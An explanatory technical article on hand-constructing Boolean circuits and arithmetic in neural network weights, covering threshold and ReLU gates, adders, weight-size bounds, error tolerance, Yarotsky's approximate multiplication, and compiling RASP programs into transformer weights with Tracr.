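# Building logic circuits into neural network weights, and how well they withstand error

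## What it means to build a circuit into a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers by which each neuron multiplies its inputs. Engineers almost always find the weights by training, in which an optimisation algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts random starting values until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a constructed network, someone who knows how to do a calculation instead chooses the weights directly, so that the network can, for example, add two binary numbers or evaluate a logical formula without training.

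Two questions about any such network are how many neurons and layers the calculation needs, and whether the network still gives the right answers despite small errors, such as slightly inaccurate inputs or weights that someone has altered.

### Circuits and neurons

The calculations built into the weights are mostly Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and passes them through gates, which are simple operations such as AND, OR and NOT. Each gate reads some of the inputs, or the outputs of earlier gates, and produces a 0 or 1. The number of inputs a gate reads is its fan-in. The number of gates is the circuit's size, and the longest path through the gates is its depth. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, an OR gate and a NAND gate (AND followed by NOT) both read the two inputs, and an AND gate combines their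 results. This circuit has size three and depth two, and every gate has fan-in two. Boolean circuits can also do arithmetic. An adder, for instance, is a Boolean circuit that acts on the binary digits of two numbers.

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z, the pre-activation. A threshold gate outputs 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Modern networks more often use the ReLU, max(0, z), or a smooth variant of it.

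A threshold gate with two inputs computes AND when both weights are 1 and the bias is −1.5. Its pre-activation is −1.5 when both inputs are 0, −0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.5 when both are 1. The gate's margin is the smallest change in pre-activation that would flip the output for at least one input pair, which here is 0.5.

Turning a whole circuit into a network is then mostly a matter of assigning one neuron to each gate and one layer to each step of depth. But each layer in a plain network takes input only from the layer just before it, so extra neurons must copy forward any value that a later layer needs. These can outnumber the neurons that do the logic. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, designed a small working computer out of threshold gates whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. It has 17,598 gates, but needs 41,967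 neurons when arranged in layers.

Many recent constructions target the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it in two stages. The first stage, attention, moves information between positions. It scores how well a query computed at one position matches the keys computed at others, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up vectors from those positions in these proportions. The second stage, an MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small network that works on each position separately, using a weight matrix, a nonlinearity and a second weight matrix. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute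 a score for every possible next token. A circuit builder can use chosen directions in the residual stream to hold bits, the MLPs as gates, and attention as the wiring between positions. A bit in the stream stays there until a layer changes it, so the circuit doesn't need neurons to copy it from layer to layer.

### Setting weights without training

The idea is as old as the artificial neuron. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described an idealised nerve cell that either fires or stays silent. It fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active at once and none of its inhibitory synapses are. They proved that a formula of propositional logic, with time delays added, describes the behaviour of any net without loops, and conversely that for every such formula there is a loop-free net that realises it. The second proof gives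 what they called a procedure for "constructing nervous nets to order", which starts from four tiny nets, for delay, OR, AND and AND NOT, and joins them together from the innermost bracket of the formula outwards.

McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is the illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin only for a moment leaves a sensation of heat. In their net, the heat neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier. The cold neuron fires only after two steps of cold in a row. A neuron with a positive threshold cannot fire when nothing excites it, so the nets could not compute any formula that is true when all its parts are false, including plain NOT. A positive bias has since removed this restriction. For example, a threshold gate with weight −1 and bias 0.5 outputs 1 exactly when its input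 is 0.

McCulloch and Pitts set everything by hand, and people still do. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) cites Dugan and colleagues, who in 2025 built MLPs by hand to store facts for transformers. A second method uses a compiler, which translates source code or a circuit description into weights by fixed rules. Since 2026, a third method, weight-space programming, has had a language model write the weights itself. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, traces the term to a blog post of 2 November 2026 from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Oksanen notes that a compiler needs a program in a formal language, whereas the language model starts from a description in ordinary language.

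The methods also differ in how their correctness is established. A hand construction comes with a derivation that a reader can check, and a proof that a compiler's rules are correct covers every network it produces. Lehmann (2026) points out in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* that language models give no correctness guarantee, so someone has to test each network they write. This testing can go beyond a few sampled cases. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a language model wrote networks for ten games with a stated derivation for every coefficient, and the researchers checked each network against a separately written oracle.

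### Why interpretability researchers build such networks

Much of the interest in building circuits into weights comes from interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Researchers in this field have few networks with known workings on which to check their methods. They often look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as "is written in French". Usually nobody knows what a trained network's features are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, explains that researchers therefore have to judge their methods for recovering features by indirect evaluations, and that a high score can mislead. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activity into candidate features, score close to their normal level on several of these evaluations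 even when their directions have barely moved from random starting values.

A researcher who constructs a network knows its true mechanism and can check whether an interpretability method finds it. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs into transformer weights for this purpose in 2023. A looser variant is to train a network on a known function. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained networks on randomly chosen Boolean formulas, then used the most closely correlated columns of the first weight matrix to infer which inputs each formula paired. The first-layer weights were enough to reconstruct the entire formula, as long as the network had seen enough samples to generalise fairly well. This is a weaker check on a method, because the researcher knows the function in advance but not how the weights should encode it.

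A construction also puts an upper limit on how many neurons a function requires. If someone exhibits a network of 100 neurons that computes the function, then 100 are enough, but showing that 99 are too few takes a different kind of proof. Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Lehmann cites a 2021 result by Springer and Kenyon on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A minimal convolutional network can run the game exactly, but networks of that size rarely learn to.

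### What counts as computing the function

"The network computes the circuit" can mean at least three things, and a proof of one is often no use for another.

The strictest standard requires the network to be correct on every Boolean input, and B input bits give 2ᴮ possible inputs. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) applies this test and calls it exact match. One wrong row in the truth table counts as failure. For 20 bits, the table has about a million rows, and a computer can check them all. The state of Norton's computer has 2,057 bits, which gives far too many possible states to enumerate, so Norton proves its behaviour in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

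Even this standard covers only inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, and only the weights as built. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) compiles a Boolean circuit exactly into a ReLU network, but it makes no claim about inputs between 0 and 1 and states that further training might not preserve the guarantee. Exact outputs also do not show that the neurons behave like gates. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* tests for that separately by checking whether each neuron takes at most two distinct values over the whole truth table. Neurons in ordinary trained networks typically take more than two.

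A second standard accepts any output within some tolerance ε of the correct value, on every permitted input. If ε is below 1/2, rounding the network's final output recovers the exact answer, so at the last layer this standard is nearly equivalent to the first. The tolerance matters more in the middle of the network, where each layer passes its error on to the next. Constructions need such a tolerance when they represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features then share neurons, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. A construction can often keep this unwanted contribution, called interference, below ε by limiting how many features are 1 at the same time, a limit called the sparsity.

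Under the loosest standard, the network need only be correct on all but a small share of inputs, so whether it passes depends on which inputs are common. The AND of 20 bits is 1 on only one of 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a network that ignores its input and always outputs 0 is right on 99.9999% of uniformly random inputs. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) goes in the opposite direction, from a trained network to logic gates, and deliberately adopts a standard of this type. It requires the circuit to match the network only on the range of features that the data reach. When circuits feed one another, however, a circuit that is accurate on its own receives inputs it was not fitted to, and the errors compound.

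A small example shows how the three standards differ. Shi and colleagues report that when two features share one dimension, a ReLU read-out recovers both almost perfectly, on average, as the features become rare. One way to do this is to store h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. Then max(0, h) returns f₁ and max(0, −h) returns f₂, provided at most one of them is 1. When both are 1, h is 0 and both outputs are wrongly 0. If each feature is independently 1 on 1% of inputs, this failure occurs on average once in 10,000 inputs, and the read-out accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. The network is therefore excellent by the loosest standard, but it fails the second because its error is 1 on a permitted input. The same network is exact if inputs on which both features are 1 are not permitted.

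### Four kinds of disturbance

All of this assumes that the network runs exactly as designed. It may not, for four different reasons.

A gate may receive a bit as 0.9 instead of 1. The threshold AND gate above corrects this error, since two inputs of 0.9 give a pre-activation of 0.3 and an output of exactly 1. A single ReLU neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1) is also an exact AND on Boolean inputs, but it returns 0.8 when both inputs are 0.9.

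The neurons may be noisy. If the noise is added to the pre-activation and is smaller than a threshold gate's margin, the gate's output doesn't change. In a harsher model, which Norton takes from von Neumann, each neuron outputs the wrong bit with some fixed probability, so a large margin doesn't help.

The weights may change after construction because the network is trained further or because hardware stores them imperfectly. A changed weight produces the same error every time its input is active, unlike noise that varies from one run to the next. The errors from many inputs can add up in one neuron.

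Computers round their arithmetic to a limited number of digits. This mostly doesn't affect networks with small integer weights and biases, because on 0/1 inputs their sums are integers, which common number formats store exactly up to a certain size. Constructions that depend on finely tuned fractions are more vulnerable to rounding errors.

A circuit that tolerates one of these kinds of error may not tolerate another. For example, multiplying the AND gate's weights and bias by ten leaves its function unchanged but raises its margin to 5, so it withstands ten times as much noise on the pre-activation. It does not become more tolerant of imprecise inputs, because the larger weights magnify the input errors by the same factor. Each input can still be off by just under 0.25 before the gate fails. The scaling also makes no difference if the neuron outputs the wrong bit at random.

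In a large network, the tolerances to pre-activation errors and weight errors differ more. Norton proves that errors below 1/2 on every pre-activation never change what the computer does, however long it runs. Errors in its nonzero weights are guaranteed to be harmless in every possible state only if they are below 1/512 per weight, because some neurons have 256 inputs. Replacing every neuron with three copies, each receiving all three copies of its inputs, triples the tolerance to pre-activation noise but does not change the tolerance to weight errors.

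Lehmann found similar results in networks written by language models. Redrawing a game in an unfamiliar style lowered their success rate by at most 8 percentage points, while weight noise the size of a single training update eliminated most of their success. A coarser number format changed the decisions of 11 out of 60 networks.

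## Gates and arithmetic from single neurons

Turning a Boolean circuit into a network requires weights for each kind of gate. Small whole numbers and halves are enough for all the common gates.

### Gates from threshold neurons

The table gives weights for five gates on 0/1 inputs. The fourth column lists the pre-activation when no input is 1, when one input is 1, and so on.

| Gate | Weights | Bias | Pre-activations | Margin |
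|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1, 1 | −1.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1, 1 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| NAND | −1, −1 | 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Majority of three | 1, 1, 1 | −1.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 |

The margin is 0.5 in every row because whole-number weights give whole-number sums on 0/1 inputs, and the bias puts the switching point halfway between two neighbouring sums. Larger gates follow the same pattern. An AND of n inputs has bias −(n − 0.5), an OR has −0.5, and a majority of an odd number n has −n/2. The margin stays at 0.5, but with more inputs, smaller errors can add up to it. If every input can be off by the same amount, a ten-input gate withstands errors of just under 0.05, a fifth of what a two-input gate tolerates.

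XOR is missing from the table because no single threshold gate computes it. Suppose a gate with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b did. It outputs 0 for two 0s, so b is not positive. It outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, so the gate also outputs 1 for two 1s, where XOR is 0. XOR therefore takes two layers. For example, an OR and an AND of the inputs can feed a final gate with weights 1 and −1 and bias −0.5.

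### The same gates with ReLU

A ReLU neuron can output any non-negative number, so the builder has to make its output exactly 0 or 1 to represent a bit.

| Gate | Formula on 0/1 inputs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 1 − x | 0 |
| AND | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 |
| OR | ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1) | 2 |
| XOR | ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) | 2 |
| Majority of three | ReLU(x + y + w − 1) − ReLU(x + y + w − 2) | 2 |

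NOT needs no neuron of its own, since the next layer can compute 1 − x through its weights and bias. AND, OR and XOR all use the same two neurons and differ only in how the next layer combines their outputs. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) applies the XOR formula to two B-bit strings in parallel, using 2B hidden neurons and 8B nonzero parameters in total.

The OR and majority formulas are cases of a general recipe from Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*. The recipe works for any threshold gate with whole-number weights, once its bias is shifted so that the gate outputs 1 when z is 0 or more and 0 when z is −1 or less. ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) then gives the same output as the gate. For AND, this is ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(x + y − 2), whose last term is always 0 on bits. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete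 Neural Networks*, leaves that term out, while *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* keeps it. The extra neuron matters only if the inputs exceed 1. For example, when both inputs are 1.1, the output is 1.2 without the extra neuron and exactly 1 with it.

The same source also gives an XOR of r inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If s is the number of 1s, the formula is

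ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) + …

with r terms. Each new term reverses the slope, so the function zigzags between 0 and 1 as s increases.

A single hidden layer can compute any Boolean function of m bits if it is wide enough. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) assigns one neuron to each row of the truth table. The neuron has weight 1 on every bit that is 1 in its row and −1 on every bit that is 0. Its bias is 1 minus the number of 1s in the row. It outputs 1 when the input matches its row and 0 otherwise, so adding the outputs of the neurons whose rows should give 1 computes the function. This takes up to 2ᵐ neurons, or about a million for 20 bits. Bates uses a similar layer for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The layer has one neuron for each pair of machine state and tape symbol, so a machine with six states and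 five symbols needs only 30.

For XOR, the truth-table method gives ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), which is the distance between x and y. On bits it agrees with the earlier XOR formula, but it behaves differently on inexact inputs:

| Formula | Both inputs 0.1 | Inputs 0.9 and 0.1 | Both inputs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| OR | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, from x + y | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| XOR, from x − y | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

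The ReLU AND is flat for sums below 1, so it removes small errors in two inputs that should be 0. Above 1 its slope is 1, so the two inputs' errors add up. The ReLU OR is the reverse, with a slope of 1 for sums below 1 and a flat stretch above. Neither XOR formula has a flat stretch, so in the table each gives the right output only where the two inputs' errors cancel. Threshold gates would return the correct bit in all of these cases. Errors in the ReLU versions pass into the next gate and can grow along a chain.

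### Adding binary numbers

A full adder handles one column of a binary addition. It takes a bit from each number and the carry from the column to the right, and produces a sum bit and a new carry. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) builds it from two XORs and two ANDs. One XOR and one AND combine the two number bits, and the other two combine the result of that XOR with the incoming carry. The two ANDs cannot both output 1, so the new carry is the sum of their outputs.

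Bates's version is much deeper because every intermediate value is a bit. Adding two bits takes three layers: the first computes AND and NOR, the second computes NAND and OR, and the third computes the sum and carry. A full adder does this twice and uses two more layers to combine the carries, for a total of eight. Bates's Turing machine chains seven full adders to update a seven-bit position on the tape, so this addition alone takes 56 layers.

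ReLU neurons can do it in one layer by working with the number of 1s instead of with separate gates. Let s = x + y + c, where c is the incoming carry. Then

new carry = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

sum bit = s − 2 × new carry

| s | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | New carry | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The carry is the majority of the three bits, and the sum bit is their XOR, so both formulas match the ones given earlier.

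Adding two four-bit numbers takes four of these adders, with the carry from each one entering the next. When they add 11 (1011 in binary) and 6 (0110), the values of s from right to left are 1, 2, 2 and 2. In the same order, the sum bits are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the carries are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The result is 10001, which is 17.

Each column's adder needs the carry from the column before, so the network has four hidden layers, one per column. If every layer can read the original inputs and the output can read every layer, as a transformer's residual stream allows, two neurons per column are enough, for a total of eight. (Seven would do, because the rightmost column has no incoming carry and its s never exceeds 2.) A plain layered network also needs neurons to copy values forward, so it has six in each layer. Three hold s, ReLU(s − 1) and ReLU(s − 2) for the current column, and the other three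 each hold one number for one of the remaining columns, either its finished sum bit or the sum of its two input bits. The plain network therefore has 24 neurons, or n(n + 2) for n-bit numbers. For 32 bits it needs 1,088 neurons, compared with 64 for the network with direct connections.

Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers. It began when he asked two coding agents to train one with at least 99% accuracy, and they returned models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Entries with hand-coded weights have a separate category because they prove that an architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find such weights.

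### How large the weights have to be

The four-bit adder needs four layers only because its weights are small. The carry out of the leftmost column is 1 exactly when the two numbers add up to at least 16. A single threshold gate can check this with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 on the bits of each number. The other carries have similar gates over fewer bits, and Krishnan and Mossel's recipe turns each gate into two ReLU neurons, so all eight neurons fit in one hidden layer. But the gate for the leftmost carry tolerates much less input error than the majority gate in a single full adder. Its weights add up to 30, so it can fail when every input is off by 1/60, while the majority gate withstands errors of just under 1/6.

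Comparing two numbers requires the same doubling of weights. Kılıç (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Representations*, writes the test for whether a three-bit number X is at least as large as Y as

4X₃ + 2X₂ + X₁ ≥ 4Y₃ + 2Y₂ + Y₁

A single threshold gate with whole-number weights cannot make this comparison with smaller weights. The gate must output 1 when X and Y both equal some number A, and 0 when Y rises to A + 1. So the weighted sum of Y's bits must grow by at least 1 each time Y goes up by 1. Since this sum is 0 when Y is 0, it is always at least as large as Y. When Y is 2ᵏ, only one of its bits is 1, so that bit's weight must be at least 2ᵏ. Comparing two 64-bit numbers therefore takes a weight of at least 2⁶³, or about 9 × 10¹⁸. Dividing all the weights by 2⁶³ would bring them down to 1 or less, but it would also shrink the margin from 0.5 to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

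Some threshold functions need far larger weights than comparison does. Håstad's *On the size of weights for threshold gates* constructs a function of n inputs, with n a power of 2, for which every weight must be around 2^((n log₂ n)/2 − n). Its inputs are the values of an unknown function f of log₂ n bits, written as 1 and −1. The gate measures the correlation of f with each of the n possible parity functions, in an order that puts parities of fewer bits first, and outputs the sign of the last nonzero correlation. Each nonzero correlation must therefore outweigh all the earlier ones combined. Håstad proved that the weight on a parity of k bits must exceed the previous weight by a factor of at least 2^(k−1) − 1. An average parity involves half of the log₂ n bits, and multiplying the factors for all n parities gives the bound.

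By the exact form of Håstad's theorem, some threshold gate with 1,024 inputs needs weights of at least about 2³⁷⁵⁰. Comparing two 512-bit numbers, which takes the same number of inputs, needs only 2⁵¹¹. No threshold gate with this many inputs needs weights larger than about 2⁴¹⁰⁰. These are extreme cases, and Håstad notes that for n inputs and a randomly chosen direction of the weight vector, whole-number weights of about n bits almost always suffice.

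An extra layer makes the large weights unnecessary. For example, three layers of threshold gates can compare two n-bit numbers, X and Y, using only weights of 1 and −1. For each bit position, one gate in the first layer checks whether X has a 1 and Y a 0, and another checks the reverse. The second layer has one gate per position, which outputs 1 if X has the larger bit there and the two numbers agree at every higher position. The last layer is an OR of these gates, which outputs 1 exactly when X is larger than Y. For 64-bit numbers, this takes 193 gates.

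Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov, in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates*, proved that a two-layer circuit can replace any threshold gate, however large its weights, with the number of gates and the size of the circuit's weights growing only polynomially with the number of inputs. The circuit has to find the sign of a huge weighted sum r. For each power of two, 2ˡ, a block of gates outputs the sign of r when the size of r is between 2ˡ and 2ˡ⁺¹, and usually outputs 0 otherwise. Each block can use small weights because it leaves out the binary digits of r far above and far below 2ˡ, but this makes its output wrong for a small share of the possible values of r. To correct these errors, Goldmann and colleagues multiplied r by many random positive numbers, which leave its sign unchanged, and had the top gate add up the blocks for all the multiples. They proved that some choice of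 multipliers gives the right sign on every input.

The same method turns a whole circuit of depth d into one of depth d + 1 with small weights. The depth grows by only one because the sum at the top of each replacement circuit can go straight into the next gate's own sum. However, a circuit with n gates can grow to n^c gates, where c is exponential in d. Goldmann and colleagues report that Goldmann and Karpinski later found an explicit construction whose increase in size does not depend on the depth. Kılıç proved that a two-layer circuit can compute the comparison function with weights that grow only in proportion to the number of bits n, whereas an earlier construction needed weights of order n². The earlier construction gives its weights explicitly, but Kılıç's proof shows only that suitable weights exist.

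Repeated unweighted connections can also replace small weights, since a weight of 3 on one input has the same effect as three connections of weight 1. Kılıç replaces a gate whose weights are 1, 2, 4 and 3 with one that has ten unweighted inputs. Doing this for the 64-bit comparison would take more than 10¹⁹ connections.

### Exact and approximate multiplication

Networks can multiply whole numbers exactly, because multiplying two bits is the same as taking their AND. As in long multiplication, the network multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adds up the shifted rows. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the rows are 11 and 110, which add up to 1001, or 9. Multiplying two four-bit numbers takes 16 AND neurons and three four-bit additions. With direct connections between layers, each addition needs eight neurons, so the multiplier has 40 neurons in total. Chaining the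 additions makes the network deep, but Goldmann and colleagues report a result of Siu and Roychowdhury that three layers of threshold gates with small weights can multiply numbers of any length with a polynomial number of gates; two layers are not enough.

A network can also multiply a bit x by a real number a exactly. If a is between 0 and M, then x × a = ReLU(a − M(1 − x)). When x is 1, the neuron outputs a. When x is 0, the pre-activation is a − M, which is at most zero, so the neuron outputs 0. This is a special case of a two-neuron formula by Krishnan and Mossel, in which the bit chooses which of two constants multiplies a. The large weight M makes the formula sensitive to errors in the bit. With M = 100, a bit of 0.99 instead of 1 lowers the result by 1.

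Krishnan and Mossel used a chain of these steps to study how much depth exact arithmetic requires. Their example function multiplies square roots of different primes, with each of n input bits deciding whether one of the roots is included. A network of constant width computes the product exactly in n + 1 layers. Any exact network of width w and depth d must have w^d at least proportional to 2ⁿ, so a much shallower network would have to be far wider. The proof counts paths through the network. On 0/1 inputs, every output is a sum of some of the paths' weight products, and a small network has too few paths to produce all 2ⁿ possible answers, which are linearly independent over the rationals. The bound applies only to infinite precision. If the first N binary digits of the product are enough, a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute them with a number of gates polynomial in n and N.

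With two real numbers, exact multiplication is impossible. The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, while the graph of a product is curved. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed how to approximate it efficiently, beginning with the square of a single number x between 0 and 1. The building block is a tooth-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

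g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth, so after s applications the result, g_s, is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth. Yarotsky then subtracts ever smaller sawtooths from x:

f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4ᵐ

This works because f_m is the curve x² with straight lines drawn between points spaced 2⁻ᵐ apart. Each new sawtooth lowers the midpoint of every line onto the curve and leaves the existing points where they are. A straight line between two points on x² lies above the curve by at most a quarter of the squared spacing, which makes the largest error 2^(−2m−2). As *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) points out, the approximation is never below x². For x = 0.3, whose square is 0.09, the first four steps give:

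| m | g_m(0.3) | f_m(0.3) | Error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.090625 | 0.000625 | 0.00098 |

Each step adds one layer and divides the largest possible error by four. According to *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), reaching an error of ε requires a depth of at most log₂(1/ε)/2, rounded up, plus 1, with at most five neurons per layer. An error of one in a million thus takes at most 11 layers. Yarotsky proved that with a single hidden layer, the number of neurons must grow at least in proportion to 1/√ε, which is on the order of a thousand for the same accuracy.

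Squares turn into products through the identity

xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²)

The squaring network accepts only numbers between 0 and 1, so for x and y between −M and M the inputs must first be scaled down. The product is then

2M² × (f_m(|x + y|/2M) − f_m(|x|/2M) − f_m(|y|/2M))

The leading factor must be 2M², as setting x = y = M shows, not the M²/8 printed in Yarotsky's paper. The approximate squares are never smaller than the true ones, so their errors partly cancel, and the product's error is at most M²/4ᵐ. Doubling the range of the inputs therefore requires one more step for the same accuracy. The result is exactly 0 whenever x or y is 0, because the remaining two squares cancel.

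With M = 1 and a single step, the formula simplifies to ReLU(x + y − 1) for inputs between 0 and 1. This is the one-neuron AND gate, so the gate is the crudest version of Yarotsky's multiplication. For 0.9 × 0.9 it gives 0.8 instead of 0.81. Its error is largest at 0.5 × 0.5, where it gives 0 instead of 0.25, and each further step divides this maximum error by four.

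## Compilers that turn programs into transformer weights

Setting weights gate by gate is manageable for an adder, but a longer program requires a compiler. To produce a transformer, the compiler needs a source language whose operations attention and MLPs can perform.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program works on whole sequences, each with one entry per input position. It starts with two sequences, `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, for example by adding 1 to it or comparing it with a letter. Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together move information between positions. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a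 condition. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of a sequence's entries at the positions marked for it.

Three lines of RASP compute, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx" they give:

| RASP line | Result | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | MLP |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position marks itself and all earlier ones | Attention scores |
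| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Attention output |

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether `select` marks a pair of positions can depend only on those two positions, as in attention. These restrictions let Weiss and colleagues work out the size of a transformer from the program. Each aggregation needs an attention head in a later layer than its inputs, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest MLP where its inputs are available.

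Reversing a sequence, for example, takes two layers with one head each. The first head finds the length, and the second fetches the token from the opposite end. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on this task, two-layer models averaged 99.9% accuracy and one-layer models 23.1%. But a program's size is only an upper limit on what the task requires. Their sorting program also uses two layers, yet trained one-layer transformers averaged 99.0% on sorting, apparently by counting how often each token of the small alphabet occurred.

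Weiss and colleagues worked out which head or MLP would do each operation, but they did not produce the weights.

### From program to weights with Tracr

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a decoder-only transformer, the type used for language models. It works in six stages, which the "x" program can illustrate.

Tracr first traces the program to build a graph. The input tokens and positions are the starting points, every operation is a node, and arrows run from each value to the operations that use it.

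In the second stage, Tracr lists the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. With at most four tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. Tracr needs these lists for its categorical variables, which get one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0 (one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds its value. In this program the tokens and positions are categorical, while `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical.

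The third stage translates each node separately, using a library of hand-made blocks. The node `is_x` becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table, reading the token's dimensions and writing 1 if the token is "x". The node `frac_prevs` becomes an attention head with two matrices. One matrix gives each pair of positions a score of 1 if `prevs` marks the pair and 0 if not. The other copies `is_x` from the attended positions into the dimension for `frac_prevs`.

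A RASP program can select no positions, but an attention head cannot, because its attention proportions always sum to one. Tracr therefore puts an extra token at the start of every input and can give it a score of 1/2, so that it receives attention only when no other position scores 1. Tracr also multiplies all the scores by 100, so that the softmax function, which converts scores into proportions, divides the attention almost equally among the selected positions and gives the others almost none.

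The fourth stage assigns blocks to layers. Attention comes before the MLP in each layer, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x`, so Tracr puts `is_x` in the first MLP and `frac_prevs` in the second attention block. The first attention block and the second MLP do nothing. Tracr chooses layers by rules of thumb, so the result is always correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary.

In the fifth stage, every variable gets its own directions in the residual stream and keeps them through all the layers, so writing one variable leaves the others unchanged. The stream for the "x" program has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including a constant 1 for biases, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

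The last stage produces the weight matrices. Tracr merges blocks that run in the same layer, splits each head's two matrices into the usual four (query, key, value and output), and pads everything to the same size.

When the finished network runs on "xacx", the first MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the `is_x` dimension at the four positions. At the last position, the second attention block gives each of the four positions a weight of 1/4 and writes the weighted sum of their `is_x` values, 1/2, into the `frac_prevs` dimension.

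Averaging can also be used to count. RASP's `selector_width` operation returns how many positions a selection marks. Tracr compiles it into a head that attends equally to the extra token and to the w marked positions, so the extra token's share of the attention is 1/(1 + w). An MLP then converts this share into w. To sort the numbers 3, 1, 2, a program counts how many inputs are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0 and 1, and a second head moves each number to the position given by its count. The shares get closer together as the count rises. For counts of 2 and 3 they are 1/3 and 1/4, but for 99 and 100 they differ by only about 0.0001, so the MLP needs a much more accurate input to tell them apart.

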